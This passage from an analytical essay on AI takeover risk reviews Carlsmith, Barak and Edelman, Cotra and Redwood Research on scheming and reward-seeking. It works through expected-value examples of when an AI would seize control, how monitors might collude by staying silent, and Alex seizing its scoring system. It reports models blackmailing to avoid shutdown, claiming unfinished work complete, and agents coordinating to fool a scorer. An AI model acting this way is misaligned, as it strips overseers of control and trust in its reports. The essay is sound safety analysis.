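Some of his conditions concern the AI as an agent. It must be able to search for plans, choose between them and carry them out. Planning must also drive its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model that can write an excellent plan may still produce its next output without any planning. The AI must also behave coherently enough over time to carry out the plan it chose. Finally, its search must include a plan for taking over, which it might not, just as a person going to fetch coffee doesn't normally consider world domination as a way to make sure of getting it.

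Other conditions concern its goals. Some part of its motivation must be directed at outcomes in the world. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for the takeover to succeed and for the resulting power to be of use. Carlsmith considers the usual case for such a long horizon hazy. People will want AI systems to do things like make money over the next year, which suggests motives that reach about a year ahead, but classic arguments often assume concern for the whole future of the universe. (How training affects this horizon is a separate question.)

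These conditions require much less than an ideal agent. Only part of the AI's motivation has to aim at outcomes, and its other preferences can be inconsistent. To execute a plan coherently, the AI only has to persist for as long as the plan takes, which might be an afternoon or ten years.

The AI's incentives must also favour the attempt. Carlsmith breaks these down into five factors: how good the best peaceful alternative is, how much the AI would value having taken over, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Most of these matter little in the classic arguments, where the AI is so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways. Its success is nearly certain, so it hardly matters how bad failure would be, and if it objects to killing or lying, it can find a route that involves neither. When takeover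 is difficult and few routes exist, all five factors matter, and an AI with some interest in power may do better by not attempting it.

### Patience, speed and odds

A made-up example illustrates how these factors trade off. Suppose an AI values playing safe at 10, immediate control of the world at 100, and failure at 0. An attempt to take control succeeds with probability 0.2, which depends on the strength of the opposition. The AI is impatient, so each year of delay halves the value of control. If control is t years away, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 100 × (1/2)^t.

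| Time until control | Value of control after the delay | Value of the attempt | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 3.1 | 0.6 | Play safe |
| One year | 50 | 10 | Indifferent |
| One month | 94 | 19 | Attempt |

An impatient AI can still have reason to seize control if it can do so quickly enough. The AI has the same goals and the same impatience in every row. If the attempt takes five years, the AI won't make it even if success is certain, because success would be worth only 3.1, less than the 10 needed to justify trying. If it takes one month, the AI makes the attempt despite an 80% chance of failure. A more patient AI, for which control loses only 5% of its value each year, would value the five-year attempt at about 15 and make it.

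The impatient AI will also accept a longer delay if the takeover is easier. If the probability of success rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the longest delay it will accept rises from one year to about two years and seven months. A short planning horizon therefore gives some protection against slow, difficult takeovers but very little against quick, easy ones.

The other factors can reverse the decision even when control is a month away. If the AI could earn and spend money lawfully, playing safe might be worth 30 to it, more than the 19 it expects from an attempt. If failure is worth −20 instead of 0, the expected value of an attempt falls to about 3. A strong objection to deceiving people would lower that value further.

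An AI doesn't have to calculate expected values as correctly as these sums assume to attempt a takeover. Turner and Tadepalli include a standard rule for an agent that usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when the options are close. The agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(value/T), where a larger T makes its choices more random. With T = 10, it makes the one-month attempt about 71% of the time. If the probability of success were 0.9, the attempt would be worth about 85. The agent would then make it more than 99.9% of the time, so an agent needs very little precision to choose takeover when it is that attractive.

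The same looseness also leads the agent to make attempts that are worth less than playing safe. The five-year plan is worth 0.6 and playing safe is worth 10, but the agent still attempts the plan about 28% of the time. It would probably fail, but threats and rewards that would keep a carefully calculating agent from trying are less reliable against one that chooses this loosely.

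## Whether systems with short horizons could seek control

A short planning horizon makes slow takeovers unattractive, so developers might avoid much of the danger by building only systems that plan a short way ahead. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that these developers probably wouldn't lose to rivals whose AI plans for years. Their essay remains the strongest case that short-sighted AI could be both safe and useful enough.

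### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if pursuing it requires planning over long periods and among many other agents, on the scale a world takeover would need. Raising a company's market value over the next decade qualifies, but picking shares for next week doesn't. Designing a bridge doesn't qualify either, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Short-term systems in this sense can still act in the world, for instance by driving cars or trading. In every case, somebody can judge their work when they deliver it.

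The essay states two hypotheses that must both hold before people lose control:

- There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
- In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

Barak and Edelman assume for the sake of argument that long-term AI exists, but they doubt that it would dominate. To take over, it would have to beat people who will have short-term AI to write their software and guard their networks.

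Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will raise market share, which the human can check. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy with no such short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through a huge number of possible replies. The firm would benefit only if it followed the strategy to the end. Barak and Edelman doubt that company boards would trust an AI this far, or that such strategies work in a world much less predictable than chess.

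In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described a related picture, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. He imagined a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task and then stop, rather than one general agent. Even the work of improving AI would be divided this way. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), contrasts this with her own scenario, in which a company trains one general model and later specialises copies of it. Developers train today's agents more as Cotra described, although many of them still do bounded jobs for a user, as Drexler expected. The difference matters because services that are all copies of one model may share its faults and aims.

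Barak and Edelman rest their case on six claims:

1. The longer the horizon, the less it helps to be better at processing information.
2. People may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from long-term systems.
3. Scaling laws, which relate an AI system's performance to its data and computing power, may limit how far it can improve itself by rewriting its own software.
4. In reinforcement learning, the training signal may shrink exponentially as the horizon grows.
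5. Developers will train some powerful systems on short-term objectives.
6. Training on a short-term objective will reliably produce a long-term goal only if the two are correlated or causally related.

### Forecasts and Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman think an AI's superior intellect would count for less in long-term strategy than in engineering, because business and politics resemble weather forecasting. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one a few days ahead, but its advantage shrinks as the forecasts reach further ahead, until neither does better than a rule of thumb.

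They also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, grouped by later occupation:

| Occupation | Cognitive score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
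| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

If running a company depended mainly on this kind of ability, they argue, large firms would hire people from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But doctors score higher than the heads of large firms and earn a third as much.

This is weak evidence about AI. The averages reflect whom each occupation attracts and admits, and medical schools select for academic ability. Among company heads, scores rise with firm size, which if anything suggests that ability matters more as planning gets harder. The table also spans less than one standard deviation, so it provides little evidence about a system far beyond the human range.

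The forecasting point is better, but a planner can pursue a goal for next year without foreseeing next year, because it can revise its plan every week. A commenter on the essay also questioned the line between engineers and leaders. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and until then nobody could be sure the approach would work.

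### What reinforcement learning changed

The claim about reinforcement learning has held up least well. Suppose an agent receives a score only after H steps, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching a meaningful score is then 0.99^H, or 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. In 2022, Barak and Edelman could fairly say that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, but developers have since made it central to training agents. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a single score at the end of the episode as standard practice for language models. The formula is correct, but the chance of a dead end can fall. A model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing makes fewer hopeless moves and can recover from many of its mistakes. Developers can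 also restart a software task from the same point as often as they like, which Barak and Edelman rightly said nobody can do in the real world.

Their prediction about short-term objectives holds up better. Next-token prediction still gives models much of their knowledge. Barak and Edelman compared this with learning on the job: someone who reads ten pages a day takes in about two million tokens a year, so reading a trillion tokens would take half a million years (not five million, as they wrote). But developers now add training on longer tasks, and Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) predicts that they will also train models on real commercial work, where models could be rewarded for the results of large projects. This suggests that developers see a competitive advantage in longer horizons, although a project of days or weeks is still much shorter than a ten-year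 strategy.

Scaling laws offer less protection than the essay suggests. They describe what a particular method achieves with given resources, and a system that improves itself could find a better method.

So far, AI does seem to do best at work people can check, as expected. In the Redwood essay, a researcher who ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult projects reports that they often skipped parts of the work and then described it as complete. The problem was worst where results were hard to check, and on conceptual writing the models barely seemed to try. Barak and Edelman had attributed AI's likely weakness in long-range strategy to the world's unpredictability, but the Redwood researcher blames poor grading, which developers have a better chance of fixing.

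Barak and Edelman illustrate their last claim with an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its future work. It could write one faulty test, accepting a low score now to get high scores later. They thought this worry was unfounded because training would reward each task separately. The cheating the Redwood researcher saw largely fits their view. The models tried to look successful at the current task, apparently through a jumble of habits, and he didn't think they had coherent misaligned goals.

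An incident in 2026 fits Barak and Edelman's view less well. According to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated during an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and trying to fool its automated scorer. They justified the "sacrifice" of individual agents for the good of the "collective", and passed their work to two later generations of agents, which operated undetected for weeks. An agent that gives up its own score to improve others' chances is doing roughly what Barak and Edelman thought training wouldn't produce. Still, this was a single incident, and fooling a scorer is a modest aim.

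### Whose side the helpers are on

People aided by short-term AI are a strong rival to a long-term AI only if the help is good and the AI helpers stay loyal. Barak and Edelman point out that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one, so people could use AI work that they couldn't have produced themselves. The Redwood researcher's experience partly supports this. Separate copies of a model assessed straightforward work reasonably well, but they sometimes accepted a persuasive write-up's claim that a failed project had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when he had told them to look for that exact type of cheating.

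An AI that tries to do well only where someone might check will produce safety research that looks better than it is, which Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) calls "Potemkin work". Research on making AI more capable should suffer less, because researchers can soon test whether a new method works. Short-horizon AI might therefore speed up the arrival of dangerous systems more than it helps people defend against them.

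Chess also gives some reason to doubt the value of human–AI teams. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that such teams used to beat chess programs playing alone. There seems to have been no major tournament for these teams since AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, presumably because the humans no longer add anything. But chess is a short-term task by Barak and Edelman's definition, so this doesn't settle who would be better at running a company.

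Loyalty is the more serious problem. Even if Barak and Edelman are right that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals", such systems would have no lasting commitment to their owners.

### Goals within and beyond an episode

Training might also produce longer-term goals than developers intend. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) defines an episode as roughly the span of time over which training actively pressures a model to optimise. This may differ from what developers call an episode. Suppose they run the purchasing agent for a year but score it every Friday, and use each score to adjust only that week's behaviour. Training then gives the agent no reason to spend more this week for a discount in March, so the episode in Carlsmith's sense lasts a week. If they instead use a single score in December to adjust the whole year's behaviour, the episode lasts a year. Redwood Research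 adds that separate conversations can also belong to one episode if they share a score.

A goal that reaches beyond the episode could arise by accident. Training on weekly spending might give the agent a preference for low prices at any time, not just this week. Training pushes against this goal only when the agent gives up savings this week for larger ones later, because that lowers its score. This pressure weakens once the agent understands how its training works, since it can then see that a good score now may preserve its goal and get it more responsibility later. Carlsmith calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power for itself or other AIs later.

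Alternatively, training could turn a system into a schemer because this improves its scores. A system with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to try hard at every task, so giving a system such a goal could be an easy way to raise its scores. But training makes many small adjustments, and it is unclear whether each step towards scheming would raise the score.

Carlsmith put the chance of substantial scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed system on long, varied, real-world tasks, and the system is somewhat more capable than a human and understands its situation. He also sees reasons for comfort, since scheming requires extra reasoning, which may lower performance, and training might keep changing the system's goals however well it scored. He thinks shorter tasks would reduce the risk, which supports Barak and Edelman's advice. Ngo, Chan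 and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, share the concern that learned goals could carry over to situations unlike those in training.

Barak and Edelman claim only that short-term training won't *reliably* produce long-term goals. They acknowledge that it might do so by accident, but expect that to be easier to prevent than bad long-term goals in a system designed to have some. They also say that a loss of control would require every such system to develop more or less the same goal. If they are right, a 25% chance per system is fairly reassuring, but it is much less so if one schemer could recruit the rest.

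### A system that wants only reward

Cotra describes how a system might take over without any goal except reward. In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex using human feedback on a wide range of tasks. She assumes that Magma races ahead with development, that this kind of training keeps producing more capable models, and that Magma takes only the obvious safety measures. She thinks a takeover is more likely than not under those assumptions.

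While Magma keeps Alex in the lab, Alex earns the most reward by pleasing its evaluators and occasionally deceiving them. Magma then deploys at least hundreds of thousands of copies, which do research much faster than people can follow. Magma's staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they score the copies on crude measures such as profits.

People can't give Alex the maximum reward every time, because training works only if better results get more reward. If Alex controlled the scoring process, it could give itself the maximum every time. What it would have to seize depends on what it counts as reward. If the reward is a number in a data centre, Alex could take over the data centre, change the number and keep people out. If the reward is whatever score certain people enter, Alex could take them hostage. If it wants them to believe that things are going well, it could feed them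 false reports. Cotra stresses that Alex would be applying what it learned in training to a new situation, not malfunctioning.

Timing is the weakest part of the argument. Cotra says that Alex could keep its rewards high indefinitely, but a system that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from later rewards. It has to complete the takeover before the episode ends. Redwood Research considers that unlikely for an agent scored after building one training environment, and much more plausible for an agent that treats its whole deployment as a single episode. Developers could therefore reduce the risk by assigning smaller tasks. An agent with a small budget for improving one training method is less worrying than one told to "advance the frontier of AI capabilities". However, agents with narrow tasks may work together less well.

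A system's concern could be narrower still. In basic reinforcement learning, training strengthens the action at step t according to its return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ again discounts later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return. A system that cares only about the return on its current action will then work normally, as will one that cares about the whole episode. A single action could hardly achieve a takeover, so such a system would first have to cooperate with its own later actions. Redwood Research finds this only slightly reassuring, because cooperation might be easy to arrange.

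### Rewards that arrive late

Developers may finalize an agent's score long after it acts. Suppose they discover in December that the agent faked its results in April. They might lower the April score and retrain the agent. Cotra lists such corrections among the obvious safety measures. But an agent that has learned from them may have a reason, in April, to care who will control the records in December.

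A group planning a takeover could exploit this by promising high scores to every copy that helps. Redwood Research points out that the promise would be believable, because the winners would give up almost nothing by keeping it. The group might not even have to make the promise, since an AI could guess that whoever ends up in power will reward its helpers. In a more speculative version, the AI suspects that it is in a simulation run by a future victor to reward cooperation. Redwood Research considers influence without any communication plausible but quite uncertain.

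A made-up example shows when such promises would matter. A copy that cares only about its score monitors other copies for misconduct. It scores 1 for a judgement that developers consider correct and 0 otherwise. When it sees a crude attack, reporting it has a 95% chance of earning the point. Staying silent has a 20% chance, because it earns the point only if the attack succeeds and the winners keep their promise. The monitor therefore reports the attack. If the attack is too subtle for the developers to recognise, they will probably treat a report as a false alarm. The expected score might then be 0.1 for reporting and 0.9 for silence, so the monitor stays silent even without a promised reward.

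The result also depends on the monitor's maximum score. If scores had no upper limit, the attackers could promise 100 points, and even a 2% chance of receiving them would be worth 2 points, more than the 0.95 the monitor expects from reporting a crude attack. An upper limit on the reward a system seeks can therefore protect people even if the system's horizon is long. Developers could also delete a monitor's records after use, so that nobody could reward that run later.

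### Joining a takeover and keeping power

For a short-sighted system to join a takeover, four conditions have to hold:

1. It wants more than people already give it. Many reward-seekers would be cheap to satisfy, so Redwood Research suggests giving them most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate.
2. The benefit comes soon enough. Either the takeover succeeds within the episode, or the system also cares about rewards that someone records later.
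3. It has enough help. Copies that each want a high score for their own task don't share a goal, so they need a bargain or a common opportunity.
4. The attempt looks better than good behaviour. A system that doesn't care what happens after the episode has little reason to fear a punishment that comes later, but for the same reason it will take less trouble to hide what it did.

Suppose these conditions hold and a group of copies seizes the scoring system on Thursday. They give themselves top marks, and then have no obvious reason to reward the copies that helped them. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if the man will pay once they reach town, but by then the man has already been rescued. Copies that foresee this may refuse to help. Others may let the rest take the risk if they expect a reward either way. Redwood Research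 replies that the winners would give up so little by rewarding the others that even a slight concern for them would be enough.

Keeping power is harder, because by Friday evening every copy that took part has its score and none has goals for next week. If people regain control on Monday, the episode would be a serious incident but not an AI takeover. Control would last only if each new copy also found it useful. That might happen, since a copy that starts work on Monday would have its own reason to defend a scoring system that always gives it full marks. The copies might also do permanent harm before Friday, for instance by killing the people who could have stopped them.

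Short-term goals may not stay short-term. A copy that acquires a long-term goal has reason to spread it to others through shared notes or memory, whereas a copy that cares only about today's score has little reason to preserve that goal. Redwood Research therefore thinks long-term goals would probably win if the two competed. The author shares some of the scepticism that a desire for reward in the current episode would directly motivate an AI to take over the entire world, but suspects that more ambitious goals may have replaced that desire by the time AI systems are capable of a takeover.

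Developers could speed up this change by accident. Short-sighted cheating is fairly easy to notice, at least at first, and developers would naturally train against it. That training may produce an honest system, but it may also produce one that cheats only where nobody looks, or one whose main goal is to stay in use and which behaves well for as long as people can replace it. Cotra expects a failed coup to have the same effect, because a large negative reward would probably teach Alex to be more patient.

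## Evidence that AI errors and values are inconsistent

Even if a takeover requires only modest coherence, AI systems might lack it. In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher now at Anthropic, proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence," which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He observed that humans are apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they constantly sabotage themselves. If machines follow the same pattern, a superintelligent AI that relentlessly pursues one wrong goal is less likely than the classic arguments suggest.

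### A survey of hot messes

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with the help of 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most commonly, both. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The AI models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

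The question about coherence combined how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. The first two are close to preference consistency, while the third is closer to persistence. A large company that competently pursues a hundred different aims might do badly on the first and well on the third. This may be why the six people who ranked coherence disagreed so much, while the other five, who ranked intelligence, largely agreed.

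Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and pointed out that people may mistake behaviour they don't understand for incoherence. For example, they may judge a crow less coherent than a sea anemone only because the crow's purposes are harder to follow.

He also explained why a less coherent system could still be more effective, as humans are compared with sea anemones. An entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. Suppose one system has a capability of 10 and applies 80% of it coherently, while another has a capability of 100 and applies 30%. The second is less coherent, but its effectiveness is 30, compared with 8 for the first.

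### Bias and variance

The survey recorded opinions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, measured the behaviour of AI models directly. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Squared bias measures how far the average result lies from the target, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. The resulting score measures how consistent the errors are. The toner orders that all missed in the same direction score 0, and those that missed equally in both directions score 1. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this split for probabilities, in which bias is the gap between the right answer and the model's average prediction, and variance is the average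 gap between the individual predictions and that average.

Error incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. If one system has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, its total error is 0.40 and its error incoherence is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If another has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03, its total error is 0.04 and its error incoherence is 0.75. The second system is three times as incoherent by this measure, although its total error is a tenth as large and its variance is also lower.

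In the summer of 2025, the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software from the SWE-bench benchmark, and answered safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

The clearest result is that errors were more incoherent on questions the models reasoned about for longer, and on software repairs that took more actions. Sonnet 4 answered one question about its own disconnection differently in nearly every run. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers split runs on the same question at the median length. Errors were much more incoherent in the longer half, even though both halves were about equally accurate. But giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error incoherence in every model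 except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of questions, and their errors on easy questions were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was rather noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones.

The team also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a stretched bowl. Each network learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, and then had to descend by following its own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning that they became better at heading for the right point faster than they became reliable at reaching it.

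That experiment comes closest to the concern in the takeover argument that a system will become good at pursuing goals before it has learned the right one. But the networks had only one goal to learn, and every training example taught it. A language model trained on thousands of different tasks, with graders it can sometimes fool, has many more opportunities to learn the wrong thing.

Averaging answers from several runs makes errors more consistent. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 runs, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. For the system with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03, averaging ten runs would reduce the variance to 0.003 and the error incoherence from 0.75 to about 0.23. Averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email, although several copies could vote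 on the draft beforehand.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI may fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained it to have. In their summary, they give the hypothetical example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

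RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the measure cannot support this conclusion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, but that is no reason to think it won't pursue goals contrary to our interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

RobertM also disputed the results on size, because in most of the experiments larger models' errors were at least as consistent as those of smaller models. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the conclusion depends on how the experiments are weighted, since more intelligent systems were found to be less coherent in two of the three main comparisons. But one of those two is his own survey, which was about a different kind of coherence, and the other is the imitation optimiser. In the language models, size had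 no consistent effect.

Another critic, on the forum LessWrong, questioned the comparison between long and short runs. A short argument may be able to make only one or two answers to a question look right, while a long one can make a plausible case for any of them. Longer runs would then produce more scattered answers regardless of who was reasoning. If so, length still predicts inconsistent errors, but we can't conclude that longer reasoning makes a model less coherent. A commenter made a simpler point about the comparison between tasks, arguing that complicated tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason to expect deliberate misbehaviour to increase at the same rate, so variance will make up a growing share of the error anyway.

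The researchers accepted some of this. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that other kinds of coherence also matter for safety. They changed "incoherence" to "error incoherence" and revised their summary. Sohl-Dickstein added that the measure is separate from how often models err and from how consistent their successful runs are. He still maintains that errors that are mostly variance are much less dangerous. He argues that if a model with such errors pursues a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal will differ from copy to copy and change over time.

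This argument uses the consistency of an AI's errors to infer whether its copies agree and its aims persist, which is doubtful. Suppose the purchasing agent favours one supplier in every run but uses different means, losing a rival's quote in one run and exaggerating its delivery times in the next. If the company scores the agent by which checks each run fails, a steady aim will show up as variance. Randomness can also be part of a good strategy. A poker player who bluffs unpredictably will act differently in identical situations, and would do worse by being consistent.

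The measure is also poor at detecting schemers, which perform well in training to gain power later. Sohl-Dickstein says that scheming would appear as bias, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. That is true once the schemer acts, but while it is still trying to pass its tests, it will make only unintentional mistakes, which may be as random as any other model's.

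The better-supported part of the paper's warning is about goals that developers train into models by mistake. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. The first gap and the variance should shrink as models become more capable, but the second gap would remain and could eventually make up most of the error. The second gap was negligible in their experiments, where models were scored on things like correct answers, but not for the OpenAI agents that coordinated to fool an automated scorer. On this view, the hot mess theory gives people little reason to worry less about a system that has learned to cheat.

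### Preferences in a fixed format

Preferences, unlike errors, can't be measured against a right answer, so researchers have to ask models to choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models and asked which event they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair many times, with the options in both orders.

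They then looked for cycles in each model's preferences. If a model chose by tossing a coin for each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. This is fairly direct evidence that their preferences are consistent, and consistency improved with model size.

The researchers also tested whether a utility function could predict the choices. To allow for some inconsistency, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The predicted probability of choosing x over y is then

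P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time. These predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires.

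Choosing between "A" and "B" is very different from acting on a preference, so the researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the models still departed from their own rankings in more than a third of cases, which isn't close to how an ideal agent would behave.

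Consistent preferences are not necessarily dangerous. More capable models generally had a preference against outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, although a few capable ones did not. They had a moderate preference for other kinds of power, which did not vary with model size. Larger models were also less accepting of reversals of their strongest preferences, though the researchers found no sign that they would actively resist such changes.

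One result suggests an inconsistency that a search for cycles would miss. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and larger sums later, its answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this gives considerable weight to the distant future, but it also makes an agent's preferences change as time passes. Suppose an agent divides every sum by one plus the number of years it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, which it values at only $750. If the same sums are five and six years away, it values them at about $167 and $214, so it prefers the larger one. When the fifth year arrives, it will take the $1,000 instead. An agent that behaved this way would tend not to persist with long plans once an early payoff came within reach. Answers about imaginary money are weak evidence that GPT-4o would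 do so.

### What happens when the format changes

Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that some of these preferences came from how the questions were asked. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale, which forced it to lean towards one country in each pair, it again favoured some countries. When they used a five-point scale that included "no preference", GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

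A test that accepts only "A" or "B" is of limited use in the argument about completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. It can't reveal a preferential gap, where the model does neither, because the model has to answer as if it had no gap. An answer of "no preference" might mean a gap or true indifference, and Thornley's test with the egg and the album could help to tell them apart by slightly improving one option. If the model is indifferent between ten lives in one country and ten in another, it should prefer whichever side gains an eleventh life, whereas a model with a gap might still have no preference.

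A third possibility is that the neutral answer is just polite. Mazeika and colleagues noted that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country's people when asked outright. Its forced choices could reveal a leaning that it has learned not to admit. So the neutral answers don't prove that the forced ones were meaningless, but they do show that we can't infer from forced choices what a model would do when it is free to decline.

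Khan and colleagues found similar instability in five leading models. They asked each one 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the answers, so that "very important" came last instead of first, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

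They also tested the models on a task employers might give them, comparing 600 pairs of cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Telling a model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed its preferences significantly on three of the six values tested. So did asking it to explain its reasoning before giving a rating. If the role in the prompt changes what a model favours, copies of the model in different jobs may favour different things.

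The two studies conflict less than their titles do. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent, not inconsistent. They found that a model's choices fit together well when the format stays fixed and the noise is averaged out. Khan and colleagues found that the choices changed when the format did. An ideal agent would pass both tests, since its ranking of outcomes wouldn't depend on how the question was asked. These models came fairly close to passing the first test but failed the second. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and neither study observed an agent pursuing its preferences through a long task.

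### How far a trained character reaches

Developers try to give each model a character that stays the same whether it is chatting, writing code or running a warehouse. If they succeed, copies of the model should agree on what they will and won't do.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the behaviour of Anthropic's own models mainly to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the dilemmas the models acted on their own with software tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned from the internet about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other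 than Claude.

The team retrained Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it then resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

| Added training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons for refusing | 30 million | about 3% |
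| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour, in situations very like the test, made surprisingly little difference. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

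The advice examples did better on both counts, even though the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI and the model had no tools. Their quality mattered a great deal. Each answer went through a final revision to bring it closer to Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why, and misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped this step. In separate experiments, documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

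So a trained character can carry over from conversation to action, but doesn't do so automatically. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently depending on whether someone asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his interpretability team at Anthropic studies what happens inside neural networks partly because of the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

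Weak agreement across contexts makes it less likely that every copy of a model secretly shares one harmful aim, since whatever keeps good values from carrying over between contexts may do the same to bad ones. But it makes a model's good behaviour in tests a poor guide to how it will act in situations its training didn't cover, such as an opportunity to seize power. Developers are working to make models' character more uniform. If they succeed, the copies will agree more, including on any mistakes in that character.

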